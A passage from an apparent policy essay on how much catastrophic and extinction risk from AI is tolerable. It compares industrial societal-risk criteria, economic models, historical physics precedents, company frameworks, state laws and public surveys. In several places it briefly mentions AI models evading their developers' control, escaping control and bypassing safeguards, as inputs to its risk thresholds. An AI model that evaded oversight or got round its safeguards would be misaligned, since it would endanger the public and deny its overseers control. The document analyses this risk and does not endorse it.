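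Sharing a risk makes it fairer in one respect, though the benefits could still be very unequal. Limits on individual risk stop a majority from putting a few neighbours in great danger for everyone else's benefit, and no such minority exists if everyone faces the same danger. Extinction would also leave nobody to grieve, but the main loss seems to be to those who die. If grief were the only harm in death, Schelling's argument for letting a family fly together would make everyone dying at once better than most people dying, which few people would accept.

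The last reason is that extinction is irreversible, whereas a government that waits can usually still go ahead later. This favours waiting if the delay is likely to reveal something useful or make the technology safer. But irreversibility doesn't imply any particular numerical limit, and waiting also does irreversible harm, because people die in the meantime.

### Deaths that delay would not prevent

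About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might cure most of the diseases that kill them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) argues that these deaths justify accepting much more risk. He compares developing such an AI to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

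His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure x, building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be one in three, which is still about 330,000 times one in a million.

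Average life expectancy is a poor test of whether a risk is tolerable. Judged by that average, a project certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would be an improvement, since the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Bostrom recognises that most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. His later models give less weight to additional years and include the option of waiting while the technology becomes safer. In many of them, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls this kind of argument for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

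Whether delaying AI is worthwhile depends heavily on whether future generations are counted. Suppose a year's delay would remove the whole extinction risk, and that a successful AI would have prevented every death during that year. About 62 million people, or 0.76% of those alive, would die during the delay. If only people alive today are counted, the delay is worthwhile when the extinction risk is above 0.76%. Counting Kent's 10^17 future lives lowers that threshold to 6 in 10 billion.

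Bostrom also argues that superintelligence could help prevent wars, engineered diseases and other threats to humanity. This argument for laxer limits applies even if we give full weight to future generations, because it compares one extinction risk with another. If other causes have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ending humanity and AI would halve it, offsetting a one-off AI risk of 1% would take 20 years. If the other risks were only 1 in 14,000 per year, it would take 280 years. The argument is therefore strong only if the other risks are large and AI would reduce them a lot. A safer AI developed a few years later could provide most of the same protection.

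### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2024) asked how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster economic growth. In one example from the 2023 working paper, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance per year of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1% for illustration.

Each year of AI adds about 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10%/1%). In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or about six times the average consumption of $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, so society should eventually stop.

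When it should stop depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If γ is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

With c as consumption relative to today, the two cases work out as follows:

- For γ = 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold, after 40 years. The chance of extinction by then is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
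- For γ = 2, the value is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%, after 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction by then is about 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six times, so society should not use the AI at all, even with γ at 1.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when society adopts AI. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

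| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption is worth little if γ is 2. Today's well-being is already six-sevenths of the maximum, so even infinite wealth can add only one-seventh. Ordinary growth would eventually supply half of that gain, after discounting, which leaves one-fourteenth of the maximum, or 7.1%. Longer lives are worth much more because their value isn't capped in this way. When Jones gave the future more weight, the acceptable risk of the gamble for infinite consumption fell to 3.1% for γ = 2, but it rose to 91% if AI also halved the death rate.

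Growiec and Prettner built on this model, in a version revised in April 2026, and found much lower limits. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% per year, they would accept an immediate extinction risk of 45% if γ is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 1 in 87,000 if it is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table has 0.0028 as a fraction.)

The last two figures depend on an extreme assumption, implied by the results, that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. With γ at 2, present life is then within 0.002% of the best possible, and a year of it is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If people consumed 100 times the minimum, the same formula would give a limit of about 0.5%. The result supports Jones's finding that curvature matters, but 1 in 87,000 is not a reliable estimate of tolerable risk.

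Discounting also has a large effect. With γ at 1.5, the planner who refuses an immediate extinction risk above 0.28% would accept certain extinction 196 years after an AI takeover, because at a 3% annual discount rate everything after that point has only 0.28% of the weight of the whole future.

Other follow-up work has considered reducing the risk instead of just accepting or refusing it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculated that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified even if future generations were given no weight. Houlden extended *The AI Dilemma* to consider pausing AI. A correction in August 2025 showed that some pause was optimal in cases where faulty code had hidden this result.

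Jones noted that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones accepted that this could justify lower limits. The percentages in his table therefore leave out much of the case for a strict limit. They do show that a large enough benefit could justify a risk far above one in a million if benefits count without limit, which HSE's upper band is meant to prevent.

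### Numbers for global risk before AI

Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In a 1959 interview, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower.

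Kent could not find any such calculation. The physicists argued in their report that a runaway reaction was unreasonable to expect, but gave no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, said in 2000 that Compton had probably made the figure up and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent concluded that Compton probably did regard a risk of three in a million as roughly the most he could accept. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths, for a weapon its makers hoped would win a world war. The figure is evidence of little more than one official's wartime judgement.

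The next case involved a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. In 1999 some people worried that its collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the whole Earth into a different form of matter. Two groups of physicists thought theory ruled this out, but also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, and stars explode less often than they would if such particles were destroying them.

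One group concluded that the chance of catastrophe over ten years was below 2 in 100 million. The other group's limits ranged from 2 in 10^11 to 1 in 100,000, depending on its assumptions. An early version of its paper described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The group removed such comments after Kent criticised them, and declined to say what limit would be acceptable.

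Kent multiplied the limits by the six billion people then alive, so a chance of 2 in 100 million became 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 became 60,000. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Engineers calculate the expected deaths from a chemical works the same way, although the leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called Kent's multiplication "absurd". These figures were upper limits, and the true risk may well have been zero.

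Kent then derived a limit from British guidance on nuclear waste, which aimed for a risk below one in a million per year for events that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Five deaths at that frequency equal 0.000005 expected deaths per year. Dividing that by six billion people gives a limit of about 10^−15 per year for killing everyone, roughly 1,000 times stricter than the extended British upper line. Including future lives lowers the limit to 10^−22 per year.

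He expected critics to call such limits impossibly utopian. He argued that researchers had not seriously tried to meet them, and that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could have reduced the uncertainty at Brookhaven. He accepted that benefits complicate the comparison, since a physics experiment might have a tiny chance, possibly 10^−15 or more, of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives.

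Planners of missions to bring back rocks from Mars have used a limit of one in a million for releasing an unsterilised Martian particle into Earth's environment. This limit covers only the first step towards a disaster, so it is not equivalent to applying the individual limit to the whole world, though it looks similar. The particle would also have to contain something alive that survived on Earth, spread and did serious harm. If those further steps together had a one-in-a-million chance, a mission that just met the limit would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster. The advantage of limiting an early step is that engineers can test seals and containers, whereas nobody can measure how dangerous an unknown organism would be.

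### Risks too extreme at any likelihood

HSE has remarked that some consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood", and extinction is the obvious candidate. Taken literally, the remark sets a limit of zero, which almost no activity could meet. Nobody can prove that a vaccine laboratory, a new crop or a physics experiment has no chance of leading to human extinction. Abandoning such work wouldn't bring the risk to zero either, because natural risks would remain, and people might lose the means to deflect an asteroid or stop a pandemic.

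HSE did not apply such a standard to ordinary hazards. It expected employers to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, and said that whether to plan for an unlikely event such as an earthquake depended on its consequences. Applying this approach to extinction would mean investigating even very unlikely causes if somebody could describe a credible way for them to happen, and ignoring causes that are merely conceivable.

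Bethe treated the risk of igniting the atmosphere in a similar way. He thought the analysis showed that the necessary conditions could not plausibly arise, so it was a mistake to give any probability, even an acceptably small one. A ban on extinction risks is workable where scientists can make this kind of argument. Otherwise, a regulator has to choose between forbidding the activity and accepting some risk above zero.

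## Thresholds proposed or adopted for AI

Laws and company policies on AI now define a catastrophe by a number of deaths, but they almost never set a limit on how likely one may be. California's AI law sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. HSE's criterion for industrial sites uses a similar figure, 50 deaths, but also sets a maximum frequency of once in 5,000 years, which the California law lacks. Researchers have proposed maximum frequencies to go with such figures, but developers mostly rely on tests of what a model can do.

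### Risk, capability and marginal risk

A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a stated harm, for example to a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. A model that reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent, needs stronger safeguards. A test of marginal risk compares the risk with the model to the risk without it.

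Regulators also use compute thresholds, based on how much calculation went into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues regard compute thresholds as a first filter only, because training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger.

Capabilities are a better guide, and a developer can test them before release by having experts grade a model's answers. But the risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, whether they can get the model, and how well society can defend itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) objects that capability thresholds mostly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect these outside factors. For example, a model can become more dangerous without any change in its test score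 if a laboratory supplier stops checking its customers.

Marginal risk is useful where the danger existed before AI, as with cyberattacks. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating it as an absolute increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also point out that the baseline is often unclear. It could be a world without AI, today's world with everyone's AI systems, or today's world with only competitors' systems.

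### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. The developer first chooses the risk threshold, then builds a risk model that maps the steps from a capability to a harm. The capability threshold is the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold.

Suppose a model may add at most 1 in 100,000 per year to the chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people. Analysts expect two serious attempts a year in which the attackers use the model, and think that one working weapon in a hundred would kill that many. If the model's help raises an attempt's chance of producing a working weapon by p, the condition is

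2 × p × 1/100 ≤ 1/100,000, so p ≤ 1/2,000

The capability threshold is therefore the level at which the model's help adds 0.05 percentage points to an attempt's chance of success. Evaluators would still have to find the corresponding test score. If safeguards stopped 95% of these attackers from getting useful help, p could be as high as 1 in 100. Both values of p would have to be ten times lower if there were 20 attempts a year rather than two, and nobody has good data on the number of attempts.

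*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) links a risk tolerance, a measured capability and a measured strength of safeguards, so that fixing any two determines the third. In its fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking test called Cybench needs a certain level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% per year. The paper suggests surveying experts to connect scores with harm, for instance on which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Under the framework, a developer that cannot make its safeguards strong enough has to halt development until it can.

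A risk threshold has some advantages over a capability threshold chosen by intuition. Koessler and colleagues note that it is defined in terms of the harm itself, and that one unit, such as expected deaths, can measure the risk from both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company can divide its safety spending consistently. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the model turned out to have is acceptable.

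But it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate instead. One remedy is to split the estimate among separate assessors. One might judge how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release the pathogen. No assessor then sees directly how their answer affects the model's launch.

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions, not settle them. For example, a company that exceeds a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. A company could also keep a capability threshold that looked too lax if it had good reason to distrust the risk estimate or if the capability was very beneficial. This flexibility is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it weakens the protection against motivated reasoning, because a company can dismiss an unwelcome estimate as unreliable unless somebody outside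 the company has to agree.

### Proposals that borrow numbers from safety regulation

The most direct attempt to borrow societal risk criteria for AI came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Its paper *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the first safety policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic sorts its models into AI safety levels, based on laboratory biosafety levels, and each level requires stronger protections than the one below.

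The reviewers found Anthropic's triggers for these levels too vague to verify. The trigger for level 3, for example, was a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse. The reviewers tentatively suggested replacing such wording with limits that other industries use for events with 1,000 or more deaths. In a survey of national criteria, these limits ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. A company would choose a figure in this range as its trigger for level 4 and set the trigger for level 3 a hundred times lower, to match the usual gap between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable bands.

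The range spans a factor of a million, which leaves most of the decision to the company. Its loosest limit, 1 in 10,000 per year, is the old Canvey line at 1,000 deaths, which HSE later made ten times stricter for a single site. A company that used HSE's newer line would have triggers of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year. The reviewers also wanted proportionally lower limits for larger events, which is equivalent to an F-N line with a slope of 1. Even starting from the loosest limit, that slope would give a limit of 1 in 10 million per year for an event with a million deaths.

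These figures apply to the risk a model would pose without safeguards, whereas HSE judges a chemical plant with its safety valves and alarms in place. As a result, exceeding the figure puts a plant in HSE's unacceptable band but only requires an AI model to have level 4 protections.

Suppose an unprotected model would cause an event with 1,000 deaths once in 1,000 years. This risk exceeds even the loosest trigger, so level 4 applies. Safeguards that prevent 90% of such events would reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000 per year, and safeguards that prevent 99.9% would reduce it to 1 in a million. The trigger doesn't determine which reduction is enough. Anderson-Samways and colleagues separately recommend that companies keep adding safeguards until the risk falls below a target set in advance, so the scheme needs a second number for the remaining risk.

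They also argued against triggers that depend on a moving baseline. Anthropic's provisional trigger for level 4 was that AI had become the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. One estimate put the annual chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people, without AI, above 1%. AI would have had to add roughly another 1% before the trigger applied, which is 100 times the loosest limit in the survey. If biotechnology raised the risk without AI to 10%, AI could add another 10% before the trigger applied. If better policing lowered that risk, an unchanged model could cross the trigger.

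In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, base their thresholds more on capabilities. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches their threshold if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources, such as scientific papers and technical manuals. They want thresholds to leave a margin of safety. For a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone will be able to download, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. They also recommend that some thresholds ignore safeguards, because users can often trick a model into bypassing them or retrain it to remove them.

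Evaluators can also apply the margin when they interpret results. Suppose the threshold is an increase of four percentage points in novices' success at a dangerous task, and a trial finds an increase of two points, with an uncertainty range of minus one to five. The model passes if evaluators use the average but fails if they use the upper end of the range. Raman and colleagues recommend further testing with a larger sample in such cases.

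They also suggest grading deaths in bands such as 0–10 and 11–100, much like the logarithmic axis of an F-N graph. But they don't set a maximum probability for each band, and their examples of more precise thresholds use letters such as x and y in place of percentages, so the proposal is more a template than a limit.

The best-known figure for loss of control comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. In December 2025, commenting on the Future of Life Institute's safety ranking of AI companies, Russell asked for proof that the companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he described as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors.

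The limit of 1 in 100 million per year would allow 82 expected deaths per year if losing control killed everyone. It is 100 times stricter than one in a million, but about 8,000 times looser than the British upper line extended to the world's population. It is also 500 times stricter than the 1 in 200,000 per reactor that HSE's 1988 limit implied for a programme of 20 reactors. A stricter limit makes sense because no reactor accident could kill everyone, but the figure is then based on a judgement about extinction rather than on reactor practice.

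Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has urged companies to calculate what he and his colleagues call the "Compton constant", the probability that the race to build human-level AI ends with humans losing control. The name refers to Arthur Compton's supposed limit of three in a million on the probability of igniting the atmosphere. The constant is an estimate of risk, so judging whether that risk is tolerable still requires a limit.

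### How companies and laws define a catastrophe

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks, and other developers published theirs afterwards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Meta described outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams, without giving a number of deaths.

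California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

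In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought the bill much closer to California's law.

| Source | People harmed | Damage | Likelihood allowed |
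|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | No number; covers "foreseeable and material" risk |
| New York, bill as passed in 2025 | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No number; "unreasonable" risk forbidden |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 killed | Over $1 billion | None stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | None stated |
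| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions | None stated |

These figures set a value for N on an F-N graph but not for F. A developer with a 1 in 10 chance per year of causing a catastrophe would be at the same point on the horizontal axis as one with a 1 in 10 million chance. Words such as "material" and "unreasonable" exclude trivial risks, but two people could disagree by a factor of 1,000 about how probable a catastrophe must be for those words to apply.

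California's threshold is also lower than it appears next to HSE's, because it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. If one in three casualties died, as the two descriptions of the Canvey benchmark imply, an incident with 51 casualties would have 17 deaths.

In these laws, the severity figure determines which risks a developer must address but doesn't limit how much risk it may run. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A developer can also reduce its exposure to fines by making its commitments vague.

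The EU comes closer to requiring a risk threshold. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following its Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign the code must state in advance how they will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and must not proceed if it isn't. They choose their own criteria, but must define measurable tiers of risk and justify them. The tiers must refer to capabilities but don't have to include estimates of risk, so a developer may leave out probabilities.

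### How the company frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates developers' safety practices, scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Risk tolerance was among the weakest areas, and every company scored below 25% on it. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%.

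No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none scored above 10% on that criterion. OpenAI received 10% for quantifying severe harm, although it gave no acceptable probability. NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, which is close to the required form, but it did not seem to apply the formula to particular scenarios. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend (misalignment), because its thresholds for that risk were still exploratory. Almost no company described seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept.

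SaferAI's scoring criteria come from a framework that its own researchers wrote (Campos and colleagues), so a low score partly measures distance from a standard that no company had agreed to meet. The evaluation covered only published documents, and a company may be more careful in private or may ignore what it has published. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short.

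But none of the 12 companies had published the highest yearly chance of catastrophe it would accept, and that finding would hold under any other scoring weights.

### Per model, per developer or for the whole industry

Anyone who adds a frequency to these definitions has to say which unit it applies to, such as one model or one developer. The table shows how much this choice matters for a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for events with 1,000 or more deaths, which is what HSE's line gives for one industrial site. It assumes that ten developers each have four models in use, that all the models are equally risky, and that their risks add up.

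| The limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to | Allowed for one model, per year | Allowed for all 40 models, per year |
|---|---|---|
| The whole industry | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Each developer | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Each model | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Each of four types of risk, for each model | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 625 |

The last row allows 160 times as much risk as the first, although both use the same numerical limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration avoided this problem in its rules for rocket launches. It once had separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, each set at 30 in a million. When it replaced them with a single limit for all three, it chose 100 in a million, so the total hardly changed. Koessler and colleagues argue more generally that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios or a shorter period. A 12-month period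 would fit a company's business year, but it would miss a biological weapon that took three years to develop.

Each unit in the table has a different drawback. A developer could get around a per-model limit by selling one large model as several specialised ones, and a per-developer limit favours companies that split up. An industry-wide limit controls the risk that matters to the public, but someone has to divide it among developers, and every newcomer would shrink the existing developers' shares, as under Vrijling's rule.

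Dividing the limit equally among companies isn't obviously fair, since a start-up with a thousand customers would be allowed as much risk as a company with a billion. Dividing it in proportion to users would suit accidents, such as harmful medical advice, which become more frequent as more people use a model. It would suit biological weapons less well, because one determined user may be enough to carry out an attack.

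The number of models in use can also grow even if the number released each year stays the same. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights people have already downloaded. If the industry released 40 downloadable models a year, each with an annual risk of 1 in 4 million, and people kept using them all, the total annual risk after ten years would be 1 in 10,000, even though every model would still be within its allowance.

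Campos and colleagues suggest that a company treat its risk tolerance as a budget to divide among different risks. A developer that wants to build a strong programming model might allocate most of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks and leave little for biological risks. This works well if the budget is measured in expected deaths or expected damage, but less well with F-N lines, because of the inconsistency that Evans and Verlander found.

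### When competitors set the baseline

Even a risk limit that is well divided among developers can fail if they measure risk against a baseline that includes one another's models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six developers measured risk partly against other companies' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some were less explicit than others. Amazon compared its models with "existing tools", which might include other models, while Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same capability without equivalent ones.

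The reasoning is that a company's safeguards achieve little if an attacker can use an equally capable, unprotected model instead. Safeguards also cost money and take time, so a careful company could lose customers without making anyone safer. This reasoning can be correct for a single company's decision.

A limit on marginal risk fails when every company reasons the same way. Suppose the chance of a major biological attack is 1% per year without AI and 2% if at least one helpful, unprotected model is available. Ten companies each release such a model. Each compares the current risk with the risk if only its own model were missing, and finds no difference, because an attacker could use one of the other nine. All ten companies comply with any limit on marginal risk, however strict, even though together they have doubled the chance of an attack.

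The total risk can also grow in steps. Suppose each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available, and the yearly risk starts at 1 in 100,000. After 25 releases at that limit, the yearly risk is about 1 in 9,200, and after 50 it is about 1 in 850. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic because each step looks small to the company taking it. Raman and colleagues worry most about downloadable models, which remain in the baseline permanently.

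The premise that another unprotected model makes little difference may also be false. An attacker may not know which model is the most helpful or may find it hard to switch, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone. The premise is even less plausible for loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, and with ten models it is 9.6%. Companies can't easily check the premise, because they don't know all of a competitor's safeguards and have trouble measuring the capabilities of their own models.

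OpenAI said it would lower its safeguards in response to a competitor only after rigorously confirming the competitor's behaviour and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions would keep OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but its safeguards could still fall close to the level of the least careful one.

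European railways use a relative standard that has the opposite effect. The French principle known as GAMAB requires a new transport system to be at least as safe as existing ones, so small exceptions cannot add up to a higher total risk. AI developers could get a similar effect by measuring every model against a fixed baseline, such as the world without AI or the models available in 2023. The ten companies in the example would then all see the extra 1%.

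They would still have to decide who should act, since no single company could remove the extra risk by withdrawing its model. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator could argue that its own conduct made no difference, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

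## Who may accept the risk, and what the public says it would tolerate

Someone has to decide how much total risk is tolerable before anyone can divide a risk limit among AI developers. Researchers have tried to estimate what the public would tolerate by studying the risks people already run and by asking them directly. Neither method gives a stable number, even for familiar activities such as driving and skiing. In an Australian survey about AI, half the respondents refused a 1% chance of catastrophe even in exchange for very large benefits.

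### Starr's factor of 1,000

In 1969, the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using accident statistics to infer how much risk society tolerates. He assumed that national accident records show consistent patterns in the deaths people accept from technology, and that these preferences last long enough to predict future ones. For each activity, he estimated the benefit in dollars and the risk of death, and plotted one against the other.

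Starr drew separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities and concluded from the gap between them that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose. He also concluded that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk.

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) repeated the analysis with Starr's data and could not confirm either result. The involuntary curve depended on four points: cars, airlines, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary. Without it, acceptable risk on the best-fitting involuntary curve rises with the sixth power of the benefit, whereas the voluntary data fit a power of 1.8. The curves cross, so the ratio between them varies with the size of the benefit.

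Benefits are also hard to price. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries instead and got at most $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, this tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as Starr's gap between voluntary and involuntary activities.

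People who put up with a risk may not have accepted it, since they may have had no alternative or misjudged the danger. Acceptance depends on how large people thought the risk was, and accident records show only how large it actually was.

This makes the method almost useless for catastrophic AI risk. Widespread use of chatbots does not show that people accept a risk of extinction, because many users had never heard that experts took the possibility seriously. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned only in September 2026 that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction.

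### Asking people about everyday risks

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, about the risks of 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Participants said whether each risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The instructions defined a risk as acceptable if the benefits of further safety would not justify the drawbacks. Half of all answers called for more safety, which counts against Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with.

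In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated a 1978 survey online with 75 Americans, using nearly the same questions (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). Only 26% of answers called for more safety, perhaps because many of the activities had become less dangerous. In 1978, people had accepted somewhat more risk from activities they thought more beneficial, but the replication found no such link.

Some of the newer answers are odd. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score, yet on average considered their current risk about acceptable. They wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer but nuclear power only about two and a half times safer, although they rated skiing the most voluntary item on the list and nuclear power the least. This is the opposite of what Starr's theory predicts and raises doubts about whether participants understood the question.

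However, the ranking of activities by perceived risk had hardly changed in 35 years. Such surveys therefore seem to measure which risks worry people much better than they measure how much risk people would accept.

### What 933 Australians said about AI

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025 asked Australians about the AI risk they would tolerate. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reported these results from its 933 respondents:

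- 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, paraphrases the questions in this article and does not explain how the team recruited respondents or defined a catastrophe. The broad pattern therefore deserves more weight than the exact percentages.

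The aviation answer is hard to turn into a limit. Noetel puts the risk of flying at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. If AI were allowed 150 expected deaths per year, an event that killed everyone could have a yearly probability of at most 150/8,200,000,000, or about 1 in 55 million. But if the limit were 1 in 30 million per use, and a billion people each used an AI system once a day, it would allow about 12,000 deaths a year. Respondents probably just meant that AI should be very safe. (Noetel's claim that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying also depends on estimates of AI risk.)

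The question about a 1% risk comes closer to measuring the limit of what people would accept. If the catastrophe would kill everyone at once, a respondent with 40 years left to live would raise their life expectancy to 0.99 × 60, or 59.4 years, by accepting the offer. Half the respondents refused anyway, so they presumably weren't just maximising their own life expectancy. They may have cared about future generations, objected to gambling with other people's lives, or doubted that the benefits would arrive.

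The other half apparently did not rule out a 1% risk of catastrophe, which is 10,000 times one in a million. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% expected AI to be as safe as flying but did not rule out that 1% risk. One likely reason for the mismatch is that only the second question included a benefit in return for the risk.

### How much the wording matters

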